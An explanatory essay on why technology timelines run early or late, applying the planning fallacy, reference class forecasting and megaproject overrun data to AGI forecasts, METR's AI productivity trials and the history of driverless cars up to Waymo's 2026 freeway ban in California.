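# Underestimated technology timelines, and the case that AI could prove easier than expected

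## What makes a technology arrive later or earlier than forecast

A technology timeline is a forecast of when people will reach a technical milestone, such as a car that drives itself across a city or a program that beats the world chess champion. The forecast is too early if its date falls before the real one, and too late if it falls after. Much of the debate over timelines is now about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work. Informed forecasters put it anywhere from a few years to many decades away, and governments and companies have to plan in the meantime.

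Three claims recur in that argument. One is that people tend to finish projects later than they predicted, even when they know how their last few went. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy, and experiments on students and records of large construction projects both support it. If AI is a project like any other, the dates its builders predict are probably too early.

Another claim is that nobody knows how hard AGI is. It may therefore turn out to be easier than it looks, though listeners usually take the uncertainty as a reason to expect a long wait.

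The last claim is that techniques can have synergies, meaning that using them together gains more than the sum of their separate gains. A language model (a program that learns from a large body of text to continue and produce text), a memory store and a planning routine might each achieve little alone but a good deal together. The essay *Capabilities and alignment of LLM cognitive architectures* made this case early, when programmers had begun to wrap language models in scripts such as AutoGPT, which call the model repeatedly in pursuit of a goal. The essay predicted "low-hanging fruit and synergies that will add capability to LLMs".

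Technologies arrive later than forecast because of overruns and earlier because of synergies. Not knowing how difficult a technology will be doesn't by itself change when it arrives, though people on both sides of the argument often reason as if it did.

### How long the work takes, and how much of it there is

Forecasters of new technology can misjudge how much work is needed. This is different from misjudging how long known work will take, as when a student who knows which chapters a thesis needs promises it for June and submits it in August.

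In *When Will AI Be Created?* (2013), an article for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Luke Muehlhauser recounts three predictions that the mathematician David Hilbert made to an audience in the early 1920s. Hilbert said, roughly, that all of them would live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, that some would see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, and that none would see a proof that a certain number built from √2 is transcendental (that is, not a solution of any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients). The transcendence proof came a few years later, Fermat's theorem was proved in 1994, and the Riemann hypothesis is still open. Hilbert's errors came from misjudging how much mathematics each result still required, not from a schedule that slipped. He overestimated the difficulty of the transcendence proof and underestimated that of the Riemann hypothesis.

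The two mistakes need different corrections. A planner who knows the steps can look up how long such steps took other people, but there may be no record to consult when the amount of work is unknown.

In a review of AI timelines for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, last revised in 2016, Muehlhauser described a common forecasting method: list what current systems lack, then guess at the shortest path to human-level AI. A forecaster might decide that human-level AI needs hierarchical planning, long-term memory and a way to join logical reasoning to statistical learning, and conclude that it is at least 20 years off. Each item can take longer than the guess, but the list can also be wrong because it omits something necessary or includes something unnecessary. In *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett disagree about how complete such a list is. Barnett thinks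 only a few major gaps remain, while Erdil suspects that more will come to light as the known ones close.

### A formula for the wait

A simple model keeps the two mistakes apart:

**years to arrival = (orders of magnitude between the input required and today's input) ÷ (orders of magnitude gained per year)**

A milestone's difficulty is the total input it requires, whether research effort, computation or both. If a milestone needs ten billion times today's input, the gap is 10 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The wait is 20 years if input grows by half an order of magnitude a year, and 10 years if it grows by one.

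Many AI forecasters use a version that counts computation. Habryka, Cotra and colleagues, in *AI Timelines*, a written debate of November 2023 between the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Erdil, reduce the matter to how much computation AGI needs and when anyone will have that much. Better algorithms enter as a cut in the requirement. The growth rates in the example are not fanciful, either: Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite an estimate from 2024 that the computation behind leading models grows four- to fivefold a year, which comes to 0.6 or 0.7 orders before any credit for algorithms. (Their report, for the research organisation RAND, is an unusual source. Language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it.)

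With invented numbers, the three claims enter the formula like this:

| Case | Gap (orders) | Growth (orders a year) | Wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Overrun: slower growth than planned | 10 | 0.4 | 25 |
| Overrun: forgotten work | 12 | 0.5 | 24 |
| Unknown difficulty | 4 to 16 | 0.5 | 8 to 32 |
| Two techniques without synergy | 8 | 0.5 | 16 |
| The same two with synergy | 6 | 0.5 | 12 |

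In the last two rows, each technique alone cuts the requirement by one order of magnitude. If the two together cut it by two orders, a hundredfold saving, there is no synergy on this scale. If they cut it by four, the synergy is worth the extra two orders, or four years. A synergy could also raise the growth rate instead of narrowing the gap, for instance if a combination of tools made researchers faster.

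The model assumes steady growth, but Cotra expected growth to slow. In 2023 AI companies could still scale up by spending more on chips that were already for sale, but she thought that within a few years further growth would have to wait for new data centres and chip factories. Suppose growth runs at one order of magnitude a year for four years and then drops to a quarter of an order a year. A gap of 4 orders takes four years to close, and a gap of 5 takes eight. An error of one order, which is small for a quantity this uncertain, therefore doubles the wait. Cotra gave about a 25% chance that AI able to replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs would arrive during the period of fast growth. Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that transformative AI would arrive before the fast growth ended, which accounts for part of the difference between their dates.

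The model also assumes a single gap, but a milestone may need several components. Suppose one is 4 orders of magnitude away and gaining one a year, and another is 3 away and gaining 0.2 a year. The first will be ready in four years, but the milestone will take fifteen because it also needs the second. Synergy among the other components will not make the milestone arrive sooner.

Muehlhauser sometimes changed another forecaster's mind about one part of a model, such as how to extrapolate progress from decades when AI had little funding, but the forecaster rarely changed their overall date as a result. So a forecaster's stated model may not be what produced the forecast.

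### What counts as arrival

The input required depends on how one defines the goal, and definitions vary widely. "Nearly all intellectual work" leaves room for argument about which work and how well it must be done. Muehlhauser tried to remove that ambiguity with a definition more exact than almost any other in published forecasts. His machine must handle 95% of the occupations on the official American list, perform at least as well as the median person paid to do each job, need no more than six months of training, and cost no more than 10,000 times as much as that person.

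The wording of a milestone can greatly change its forecast date. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and of 2116, 69 years later, for the full automation of labour. The two milestones sound much alike, but the second may have led respondents to include the time employers would take to hand over the work. Electric power, for example, took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing. Even four decades would not cover the 69-year gap, so some of it presumably comes from the wording alone.

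Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad Timelines*, thinks forecasters should keep using the term AGI. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers in the valley can sensibly plan for the stretch inside the cloud, and the term stops helping only once the mist is around them and they start to argue about whether they are in it yet. That seems right for a forecast made far in advance, but comparing two forecasts requires knowing how each forecaster defines AGI.

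### The inside view and the outside view

A forecaster taking the inside view works from the project's details, such as its steps, staff and known obstacles, while one taking the outside view looks at how similar past cases, called the reference class, turned out. In a discussion under Ord's essay, one reader imagines a planner whose step-by-step plan for a project adds up to four months but whose honest estimate is six. The extra two months cover delays, some of which the planner could not name in advance.

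Choosing a reference class is harder for AGI than for a thesis, since nobody has built an AGI. A popular choice is past predictions about AI, on the theory that the field has always promised too much and that today's forecasts need the same discount. Muehlhauser checked the original sources and found that the hype was real but peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later writers have often exaggerated it. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term prospect, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. The record is a thin basis for a general discount, partly because about 70% of the individual forecasts in the collection he used came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the people one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

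Recent revisions have mostly moved AGI forecasts earlier. The median date on the forecasting site Metaculus went from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, according to Sarma and colleagues, though the site's criteria are less demanding than many definitions of AGI. The newer date could be less accurate than the older one. Still, anyone who takes an outside view of AI forecasts has to explain why the reference class should include the old optimistic forecasts but not the recent pessimistic ones.

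### What ignorance of the difficulty does to a forecast

A forecaster might think the gap is 8, 10 or 12 orders of magnitude, each equally likely, with growth at half an order a year. The wait is then 16, 20 or 24 years. If she decides that she knows much less than she thought, she might change the gaps to 2, 10 and 18 orders, which makes the wait 4, 20 or 36 years. Her middle estimate is still 20 years, but she now sees a one-in-three chance that the technology arrives within four years, which she had ruled out before, and a one-in-three chance that it takes 36.

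Not knowing how hard AI is to build is an equally good reason to doubt people who call early arrival impossible and people who are sure of it. But it doesn't give a forecaster a reason to move their central estimate earlier or later. For that, they would need evidence that AI is more likely to be easy than hard, or the reverse.

Unexpected events could also make a technology arrive later or earlier than forecast. Muehlhauser's 2013 list for MIRI has four that would slow AI down: an end to the steady fall in the price of computation, the exhaustion of easy discoveries, a collapse of society, and a reluctance to continue. It has four that might speed AI up: a breakthrough in neuroscience, the enhancement of human researchers, quantum computing, and a shock that sets off a race, as the Sputnik launch did in 1957. He concluded that nobody should be 70% confident of AI within 30 years, or 70%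 confident that it would take more than 100. Three years later he noted that one of the accelerators, a jump in incentives, had arguably been under way while he was writing the list, since AI had become profitable and industry was investing heavily in it.

Uncertainty about the growth rate has a slightly different effect, because the time needed is the gap divided by the rate. If growth might be 0.25, 0.5 or 1 order of magnitude a year, a gap of 10 orders takes 40, 20 or 10 years. Compared with the middle case, the slow case adds 20 years, while the fast case saves only 10. This is one reason honest forecasts of AI have a long tail on the late side. Ord's forecast is for AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that doubles the pace of science and technology. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

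Erdil cautioned in the 2023 debate that a forecaster can't simply make a forecast "more uncertain", because one first has to choose a typical timescale to be uncertain around. He saw no other concrete plan for AGI if more computation turned out not to be enough, so he defaulted to long timescales. His median for the automation of remote jobs was about 40 years away, with a one-in-three chance of more than 75 years and a one-in-five chance of more than 175. Another participant asked why the slow engineering he foresaw should take 30 years after 2030, rather than 300 or 3. Erdil answered that he was giving the odds at which he would bet, based on intuition. His answer shows how much a wide forecast can depend on the choice of timescale.

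### The planning fallacy in the argument about AI

In the same debate, Erdil used the planning fallacy to argue against Kokotajlo's early date for AGI, a median of 2027. He objected that it left little room for Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Erdil would correct for this by multiplying the expected wait, while Kokotajlo preferred to add about three years.

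Kokotajlo argued in his defence that the planning fallacy affects forecasts that imagine a series of steps, not those that extend a trend. Nobody halves the slope of a decades-long trend in computer chip improvement to allow for overruns. He admitted that his own earliest scenarios were step-by-step. He could easily imagine AGI in 2025, two years away, and had doubled the wait to get 2027. He also conceded that he had committed the planning fallacy before, when he assumed that some company would take the fastest route to AGI as soon as it was available.

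His distinction is sound, but it defends only half of the formula. A trend gives the growth rate but not the level at which the milestone is reached, so a forecaster can extend the trend correctly and still get the date wrong. MIRI's 2013 article found no measure that rises predictably and for which some given level reliably means that AI has arrived.

Forecasters can misjudge how far away a technology is because of unknown obstacles, which people often confuse with overruns. The planning fallacy is a bias that makes forecasters too optimistic, whereas unknown obstacles are facts about the world, and there may be unknown shortcuts too. Optimism and unknowns need different corrections. Lengthening a schedule, by half for example, offsets optimism, but only a wider range of dates allows for a shortcut. Whether surprises tend to delay a technology or speed it up depends on what the forecast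 already assumes. A plan usually follows the shortest route its author can see, so most surprises lengthen it. A twenty-year trend already reflects the good and bad luck of those years.

Cotra later found that AI had progressed faster than she expected in some areas and slower in others. In comments under *AI Timelines*, she wrote that AI systems had improved at computer tasks of a few hours almost twice as fast as she had expected, and that this was the main reason her forecast had moved earlier. She had also expected a ready-made assistant, good enough at booking flights and restaurants for her to use, to arrive before systems that could handle hour-long programming tasks, but the programming came first. She told Kokotajlo that her timelines would have matched his if the assistant had arrived as quickly as the programming did.

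## Student theses, software and large construction projects

In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman describes a textbook project he led in Israel in the 1970s. His team was writing a high-school course on judgment and decision making, and after about a year of weekly meetings he asked each member to write down how much longer a finished draft would take. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how similar teams had done from the same stage. Fox said about 40% had never finished, and of the rest he couldn't think of any that had taken less than seven years or more than ten. He rated Kahneman's team slightly below average. The team carried on and finished the book eight years later, but the schools never used it.

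Kahneman calls the accuracy of Fox's answer a fluke, and a single project wouldn't prove much anyway. But a few minutes earlier, Fox had made a guess in line with everyone else's without connecting it to what he already knew about the other teams.

Kahneman and Tversky (1977) named this error the "planning fallacy" in *Intuitive Prediction*, a report for the American military that they published as an article in 1979. They traced it to planners' reliance on the inside view. A building finishes on time only if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather holds. Each possible setback is unlikely, but there are many of them. If a project faces ten independent risks, each with a 10% chance of causing a setback, it has only a 35% chance of avoiding them all. People are poor at judging this combined risk. They may add a margin for slippage, but Kahneman and Tversky thought the margin is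 usually too small because people don't adjust far enough from their first estimate. Wishful thinking explains some of the error, though planners also make it when they are penalized for estimating too low.

### Why students repeated the mistake

The best-known test is in Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*. The three psychologists telephoned 37 students who were finishing their honours theses at the University of Waterloo in Canada. They asked each student for a best guess of the date they would finish, a date if everything went as well as possible, and a date if everything went as poorly as possible. The students took 55.5 days on average.

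| Prediction | Average (days) | Share of students who finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes well | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes poorly | 48.6 | 48.7% |

The average thesis took 64% longer than its author's best guess, and more than half the students missed even their worst-case date. These figures slightly understate the delays because they exclude four students who still hadn't submitted two semesters later.

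The guesses were still useful, because students who expected to take longer generally did (the correlation was 0.77). Many finished within five or ten days of their best guess, hardly anyone finished much earlier, and some finished very late. A supervisor who added 64% to every guess would have got the average right but overestimated how long many individual students would take.

A thesis is a large and unfamiliar task, so Buehler and colleagues next asked about 100 students to name a piece of schoolwork and a personal chore that they meant to finish within a week. The students predicted that the schoolwork would take 5.8 days and the chores 5.0, but the schoolwork took 10.7 days and the chores 9.2. On average they had been 74% sure of their date for the schoolwork, but only 37% of them met it. To test whether students were just trying to look good, the researchers told some of them beforehand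 that they would check the predictions against the results, but this made no difference.

The same three psychologists reported another experiment in 1995, in which students gave dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure they would finish a project. Only 13%, 19% and 45% of them finished by those dates. So the students' ranges were too narrow as well as too early.

To find out why students didn't learn from experience, Buehler and colleagues asked 78 of them to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. Plans for finishing it made up 71% of what they said, possible problems 3%, and past trouble with similar work 1%. Each student then explained one time they had missed their own prediction and one time a friend had. Independent raters judged the students' excuses for themselves to be more temporary and more specific to the occasion than their excuses for friends.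 A student who blames a broken printer for last term's late essay sees no reason to expect this term's essay to be late.

In the next experiment, 123 students had one or two weeks to complete a computer tutorial that took about an hour, and the computer recorded when they finished. One group only predicted a finishing date. A second group first described how long before a deadline they usually finished such work, which was about a day. A third group also described this, but then had to work out the date it implied for the tutorial and write a plausible story in which they finished on that date.

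| What students did before predicting | Predicted days | Actual days | Finished by their date | Average miss (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.5 | 6.8 | 29% | 1.8 |
| Described their record | 5.3 | 6.3 | 38% | 2.0 |
| Applied their record to the task | 7.0 | 7.0 | 60% | 1.9 |

Recalling past tasks did almost nothing to reduce students' optimistic bias, but applying that record to the new task removed it. Imagining any slower scenario might have worked as well, as Buehler and colleagues concede. The students who applied their record were still no more accurate. Their predictions missed by as many days, but were about as often too pessimistic as too optimistic. If students had copied their past record exactly, their predictions would have been far too pessimistic.

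Correcting a forecast of AGI for bias has a serious limitation. Removing a bias from the forecasts for a hundred theses makes them more accurate on average, but AGI will arrive only once, and the corrected forecast could still be wrong by many years.

### Large projects and shaded estimates

In 1957, the planners of the Sydney Opera House expected it to open in early 1963 and cost $7 million. A scaled-down version opened in 1973 and cost $102 million. Such stories are easy to find because people remember disasters, so averages are a better guide. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Bent Flyvbjerg (2006) reports that inflation-adjusted costs exceeded forecasts by an average of 44.7% for railways, 33.8% for bridges and tunnels, and 20.4% for roads. Cost forecasts showed no sign of improving over 70 years of records.

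Flyvbjerg argues that poor data alone can't explain planners' errors, because such errors would average out near zero and shrink as methods improved, and neither has happened. He attributes the bias partly to honest optimism, as Kahneman and Tversky did, and partly to what he calls strategic misrepresentation, in which planners knowingly understate costs and overstate benefits so that their project gets funded instead of a rival's.

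Overruns are consistent with both explanations, so they can't show which is right. The student experiments are good evidence that honest optimism exists, because the students had no funding to win and in some cases knew that someone would check their estimates. Flyvbjerg's traffic figures suggest that self-interested motives are important too. Railways drew 51% fewer passengers than forecast on average, while traffic on new roads was about 10% above forecast. General optimism should have inflated both forecasts. Pressure to justify railways would explain the difference, though the forecasters may also have misjudged who takes trains. Flyvbjerg expects optimism to matter most where political pressure is weak, and misrepresentation where it is strong.

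The remedies also differ. A planner who is honestly too optimistic may revise the estimate after seeing how past projects went, but this evidence is unlikely to sway a planner who understated the estimate on purpose and already knows it is too low.

Software projects can go over budget by far more than these averages suggest. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, found that cost overruns in information technology follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values remain fairly common. As an invented example, suppose 20% of projects run at least 50% over budget, and each doubling of the overrun halves the share of projects that reach it. Then 10% of projects run over by at least 100%, 5% by at least 200% and 2.5% by at least 400%. Under a bell curve the share would fall much faster, and an overrun of 400% would practically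 never happen. With a power law, a few disasters largely determine the average, so a company that hasn't had one yet will think its projects are safer than they are.

### A worked correction

Flyvbjerg's remedy, reference class forecasting, turns the outside view into a calculation. The forecaster finds how far the projects in the reference class overran, then places the new project in that distribution. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004.

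Most of the published distributions are about money. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019), a study by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, also has one for delays. It covers 200 nuclear projects, mostly power stations, and measures each delay against the schedule at the time of the final decision to build. Suppose engineers estimate that a new waste store will take 10 years. To correct the estimate, multiply it by one plus the overrun at the chosen level of certainty:

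| Chance of finishing by then | Overrun in past projects | Corrected duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 10.0 |
| 20% | 20% | 12.0 |
| 50% | 40% | 14.0 |
| 80% | 104% | 20.4 |
| 95% | 163% | 26.3 |

The median is 14 years and the 80th percentile is 20.4. The engineers' own date has about a one-in-twenty chance of being met. Most of the uncertainty is on the late side, because the 95th percentile is 12 years after the median and the 5th is only 4 years before it.

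In the same study, costs overran by more than schedules did, with a median cost overrun of 67% and an 80th percentile of 202%. So a forecaster can't infer how late railway and bridge projects were from Flyvbjerg's percentages, which all measure cost.

A Swiss energy foundation commissioned the study after calling for a larger safety surcharge on nuclear operators, so the choice of reference class is worth checking. The consultants pooled waste stores with power stations because statistical tests found no significant difference between them. But they had delay figures for only 23 waste stores, too few for the tests to detect anything but a large difference. Reassuringly, the median delay was close to 40% for both waste stores and power stations, and 50% for underground mines. The 80th percentile is less reliable because nearly all the data on long delays come from power stations.

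Even a forecast based on a good reference class can be too low. In 2004 consultants applied Flyvbjerg's method to a planned tram line in Edinburgh and put the 80th percentile of its cost at £400 million. The trams opened three years late, in 2014, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. The consultants had warned that their figure was probably too low, because the plans were at an earlier stage than the method assumes.

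Kahneman and Tversky proposed a slightly different correction that keeps more of the expert's judgment. The forecaster starts from the average for the reference class and moves a fraction of the way towards the expert's guess, depending on how well such guesses have predicted past outcomes. In their example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, similar books average 4,000, and the correlation between guesses and sales is about 0.6. The corrected forecast is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800. If the correlation were zero, the publisher should forecast 4,000 for every such book.

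### Forecasts by people who aren't doing the work

The planning fallacy applies to people's predictions about their own projects. In their last experiment, Buehler and colleagues gave each of 123 new participants information about one of the students with the computer tutorial, including the student's deadline and prediction, and asked when that student would finish. The observers guessed 8.5 days on average. The students had predicted 5.5 days and taken 6.8, so the observers overestimated by more than the students had underestimated. Nearly half the observers mentioned the student's past record when explaining their guess, while the students almost never had. Even observers who saw the student's plans but not the record guessed 8.0 days.

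Many of the people who publish dates for AGI are academics, professional forecasters and members of the public on sites such as Metaculus. They aren't building it, so the planning fallacy doesn't obviously apply to them. If they behaved like the observers, their dates would be too late, which would fit with Metaculus forecasters moving their median date earlier since 2020. But the comparison is a stretch, because the observers knew the deadline and relied heavily on it, and AGI has no deadline. When the deadline was two weeks, the observers guessed 11.7 days, while the students themselves guessed 7.4. The experiment is therefore a good reason not to add a standard delay to an outsider's forecast, but only a weak reason to subtract one.

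The leaders of AI companies are more like the planners in these studies. They predict work that their own staff will do and use the predictions to raise money, so they could be sincerely optimistic, deliberately giving earlier dates than they expect, or both. An outsider who hears such a date has reason to expect a later one. It is hard to say how much later, because the published overruns come from theses, reactors and railways rather than AI projects.

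People also knew how to make the end products of those projects, or at least knew they were possible. Students had written theses before, and engineers had built reactors. The delay statistics come almost entirely from completed projects. The 40% of Fox's teams that gave up would have no completion date to record, so a forecaster who used only the finishers would be too optimistic about a project that might fail. The bias also doesn't hold for work of every length, since people often overestimate how long very short tasks will take.

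Kahneman and Tversky recognised that some questions have hardly any record to consult, such as the date of an effective cure for leukaemia. The date of AGI is another, so a forecaster can't fill in either the average or the correlation in the publisher's formula.

They suggested a way around the problem for new products, which is to estimate the percentage by which a product will exceed its budget rather than its total cost, because planners' realism is easier to compare across technologies than costs are. The same method works for parts of AI development that have a schedule, such as a data centre, a chip factory or the launch of a driverless taxi service. It makes sense to add 40% to those schedules, or 100% to be safe. But a forecast that extends a trend, like the ones Kokotajlo defended, has no planned duration to increase.

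### Programmers who misjudged their tools

People in the AI debate do predict their own work when they estimate how much faster AI tools make them. The answer affects timelines, because AI that speeds up AI research would bring later milestones forward. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this in a randomised trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers picked 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, most of them an hour or two long, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly allowed AI on some tasks and forbade it on the others.

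The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). After the trial, they still believed that AI had saved them about 20%. This goes beyond the planning fallacy in the student experiments, since the students knew afterwards that they had finished late. A programmer who does a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it.

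METR (2025) found that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up, and considered this much more robust than the slowdown among programmers that newspapers mostly reported. A second trial supported METR's caution about the slowdown. It began in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 programmers, ten of them from the original group. METR (2026) reported in February that the returning programmers now took an estimated 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

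Both results are consistent with no effect, and METR considers them unreliable. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay, and some refused to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it. The trial therefore missed many of the cases where AI helps most, and METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than it measured. Some participants also ran several AI agents at once or did other work while they waited, so their recorded hours may be a poor measure of how long the tasks took.

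The follow-up weakens any argument that AI tools don't speed up programming. The programmers' original estimates were still wrong about the tools they had in early 2025, though a speedup of roughly the size they had estimated may have arrived within a year.

Meanwhile the estimates have grown. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of the gain in the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. Looking back, respondents thought AI was already raising the value of their work by 30% in March 2025, around the time METR's first group of programmers was working more slowly with it. The two groups did different work, so both results could be right, but the first trial is a strong reason to adjust such figures downward before using them in a forecast.

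METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. METR suspects they had its earlier findings in mind when they answered. If so, they resemble the students who had to apply their past record to the tutorial. Those students' predictions were less optimistic but no more accurate.

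## Driverless cars

Engineers already knew how to build railways and reactors when they underestimated how long the next one would take. The companies that promised driverless cars by 2020 were setting a date for something nobody had built. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, lists several of their forecasts, along with some from the press:

| Year | Source | Forecast |
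|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Nissan's chief executive | Nissan will be ready with autonomous driving by 2020 |
| 2015 | *The Guardian* | "From 2020 you will become a permanent backseat driver" |
| 2016 | *Business Insider* | "10 million self-driving cars will be on the road by 2020" |
| 2017 | Nvidia and Audi, as reported by *The Verge* | Customers will be able to get a self-driving car by 2020 |
| 2019 | Elon Musk, head of Tesla | Over a million cars with full self-driving "a year from now" |

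Google had 55 self-driving cars in early 2016, according to *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report by Kalra and Paddock. The fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles since 2009, and developers almost always kept a trained operator in the car to take over. By 2020 Google's project had become the company Waymo, which had about 600 vehicles and was beginning to remove the safety drivers. Mitchell wrote in 2021 that none of the predictions had come true.

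Some of these predictions are hard to score, because "autonomous driving" could mean a car that merely stays in its lane on a motorway. Musk's is the easiest to score and also the worst, because he made it last and allowed only a year. Doubling Nissan's five years, a generous allowance for the planning fallacy, would have given 2025. That is about right for driverless taxis in a few cities, but still too early for readers of *The Guardian* to give up driving.

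### The position in late 2026

Waymo now runs driverless cars in 15 American metropolitan areas, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Its paid rides rose from about 50,000 a week in May 2024 to more than 500,000 a week in 2026, UA.News reports in *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. Its rivals include Zoox, Motional and Tesla, whose Cybercab came under federal investigation a day after its launch in Austin. The Los Angeles Times calls Waymo the virtually undisputed leader in *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026).

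Waymo had nearly 3,900 cars in June 2026. If the fleet doubled every year from then on, it would reach 10 million in late 2037, about 17 years after the date in *Business Insider*.

Waymo's published safety record covers 271.3 million driverless miles in five cities up to June 2026. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that Waymo's cars had 0.67 crashes with injuries per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that killed or seriously injured someone were 95% less frequent.

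These are the company's own figures, and they depend on the estimate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock put the national rate at only 0.77 reported injuries per million miles, which would make Waymo look barely better than average. But the national rate includes freeways and country roads, and many injuries go unreported, so the local comparison is probably fairer. The Los Angeles Times analyzed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling, although its crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 as it added cars.

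### Why a good demonstration means so little

A car that fails once every 1,000 miles will complete a 30-mile demonstration without failing 97% of the time, so passengers will reasonably think it can drive. But Waymo's fleet drives about 50 million miles every three months, and at that rate it would fail 50,000 times. A car in a taxi service has to handle the common situations that come up in a demonstration and also those that most drivers meet once in a lifetime.

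Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a company would have to drive its cars to prove them as safe as human drivers. If a car fails at a rate of F per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a failure is (1 − F)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no worse than F, testers need about 3 ÷ F failure-free miles, enough to bring that chance down to 5%. At the American rate of 1.09 crash deaths per 100 million miles, that is 275 million miles without a death.

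The table compares a car that fails once per 1,000 miles with human drivers, and shows how much testing Kalra and Paddock calculated would be needed. The last column gives the miles that cars 20% safer than people would have to drive to have a good chance of showing it.

| Event | Miles between events, human drivers | Tenfold improvements needed | Failure-free miles to match humans | Miles to show cars are 20% safer |
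|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported crash | 530,000 | 2.7 | 1.6 million | 65 million |
| Reported injury | 1.3 million | 3.1 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Death | 92 million | 5.0 | 275 million | 11 billion |

So the car needs about three tenfold improvements to match the human rate of injuries, and five to match the rate of deaths. This comparison is too harsh because it treats every failure as a potential crash that injures or kills someone, when many failures only block traffic.

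A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars safe enough through test-driving alone before selling rides in them. They recommended simulations, pilot services and regulations that officials would revise as evidence came in.

Ten years later, Waymo has driven far enough to establish how its safety compares with that of human drivers for injuries on the roads it uses, but not for deaths. At the national rate, about three people would have died over its 271 million miles. Even with no deaths, that distance would fall just short of Kalra and Paddock's 95% standard.

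Rare failures are also hard to fix, because engineers usually have to see a problem before they can solve it. The 100-car fleet drives 60,000 miles a day. Its engineers would have 60 failures a day to study at a rate of one per 1,000 miles, but only one about every four years at a rate of one per 92 million miles.

### Karpathy's march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, took a ride in a Waymo car around Palo Alto in about 2014. It drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. In October 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him, in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, why it had then taken so long.

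Karpathy answered that each additional "nine" of reliability takes about as much work as the one before. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. He guessed that Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there. If the product needs six nines, a system that works 90% of the time still has five-sixths of the work ahead, even though it looks nearly finished.

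If each nine takes the same amount of work, a forecaster can estimate the wait by dividing the number of nines left by the number gained per year, as the earlier formula does with orders of magnitude. At Tesla's pace, the five tenfold improvements in the example would take 8 to 12 years. Karpathy was speaking loosely and didn't measure nines per mile, so this estimate is only a rough guide, but it is much closer to what happened than the forecasts for 2020. Those forecasters seem to have misjudged how many nines were left more than how fast engineers could add them.

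Each added nine of reliability makes the failures that engineers learn from ten times rarer, so it is odd that each one should take the same amount of work. A company can partly offset this rarity by putting more cars on the road. Waymo's fleet now takes less than three days to match the distance of Google's first 1.3 million miles. But running a large fleet requires money and permission, and the company's cars have to be fairly safe before it can get either.

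Karpathy doesn't think self-driving is finished. He takes it to mean that people no longer need a driving licence, and he said in 2025 that Waymo still had very few cars and lost money on them. He also pointed out that remote staff help the cars, so companies have partly moved the driver out of sight. He admitted that he didn't know the details of Waymo's system, and he favours the approach of Tesla, his former employer. Waymo has grown a lot since the interview, but its troubles on freeways support his view that the cars still need more nines of reliability.

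### Technical, legal and commercial delay

According to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, Waymo began carrying passengers on California's freeways in November 2025 and stopped in May 2026 after several cars drove into construction zones. It recalled its fleet in June and resumed freeway rides in July with new software. In November 2026, three more cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. California's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state until the company fixes the problem.

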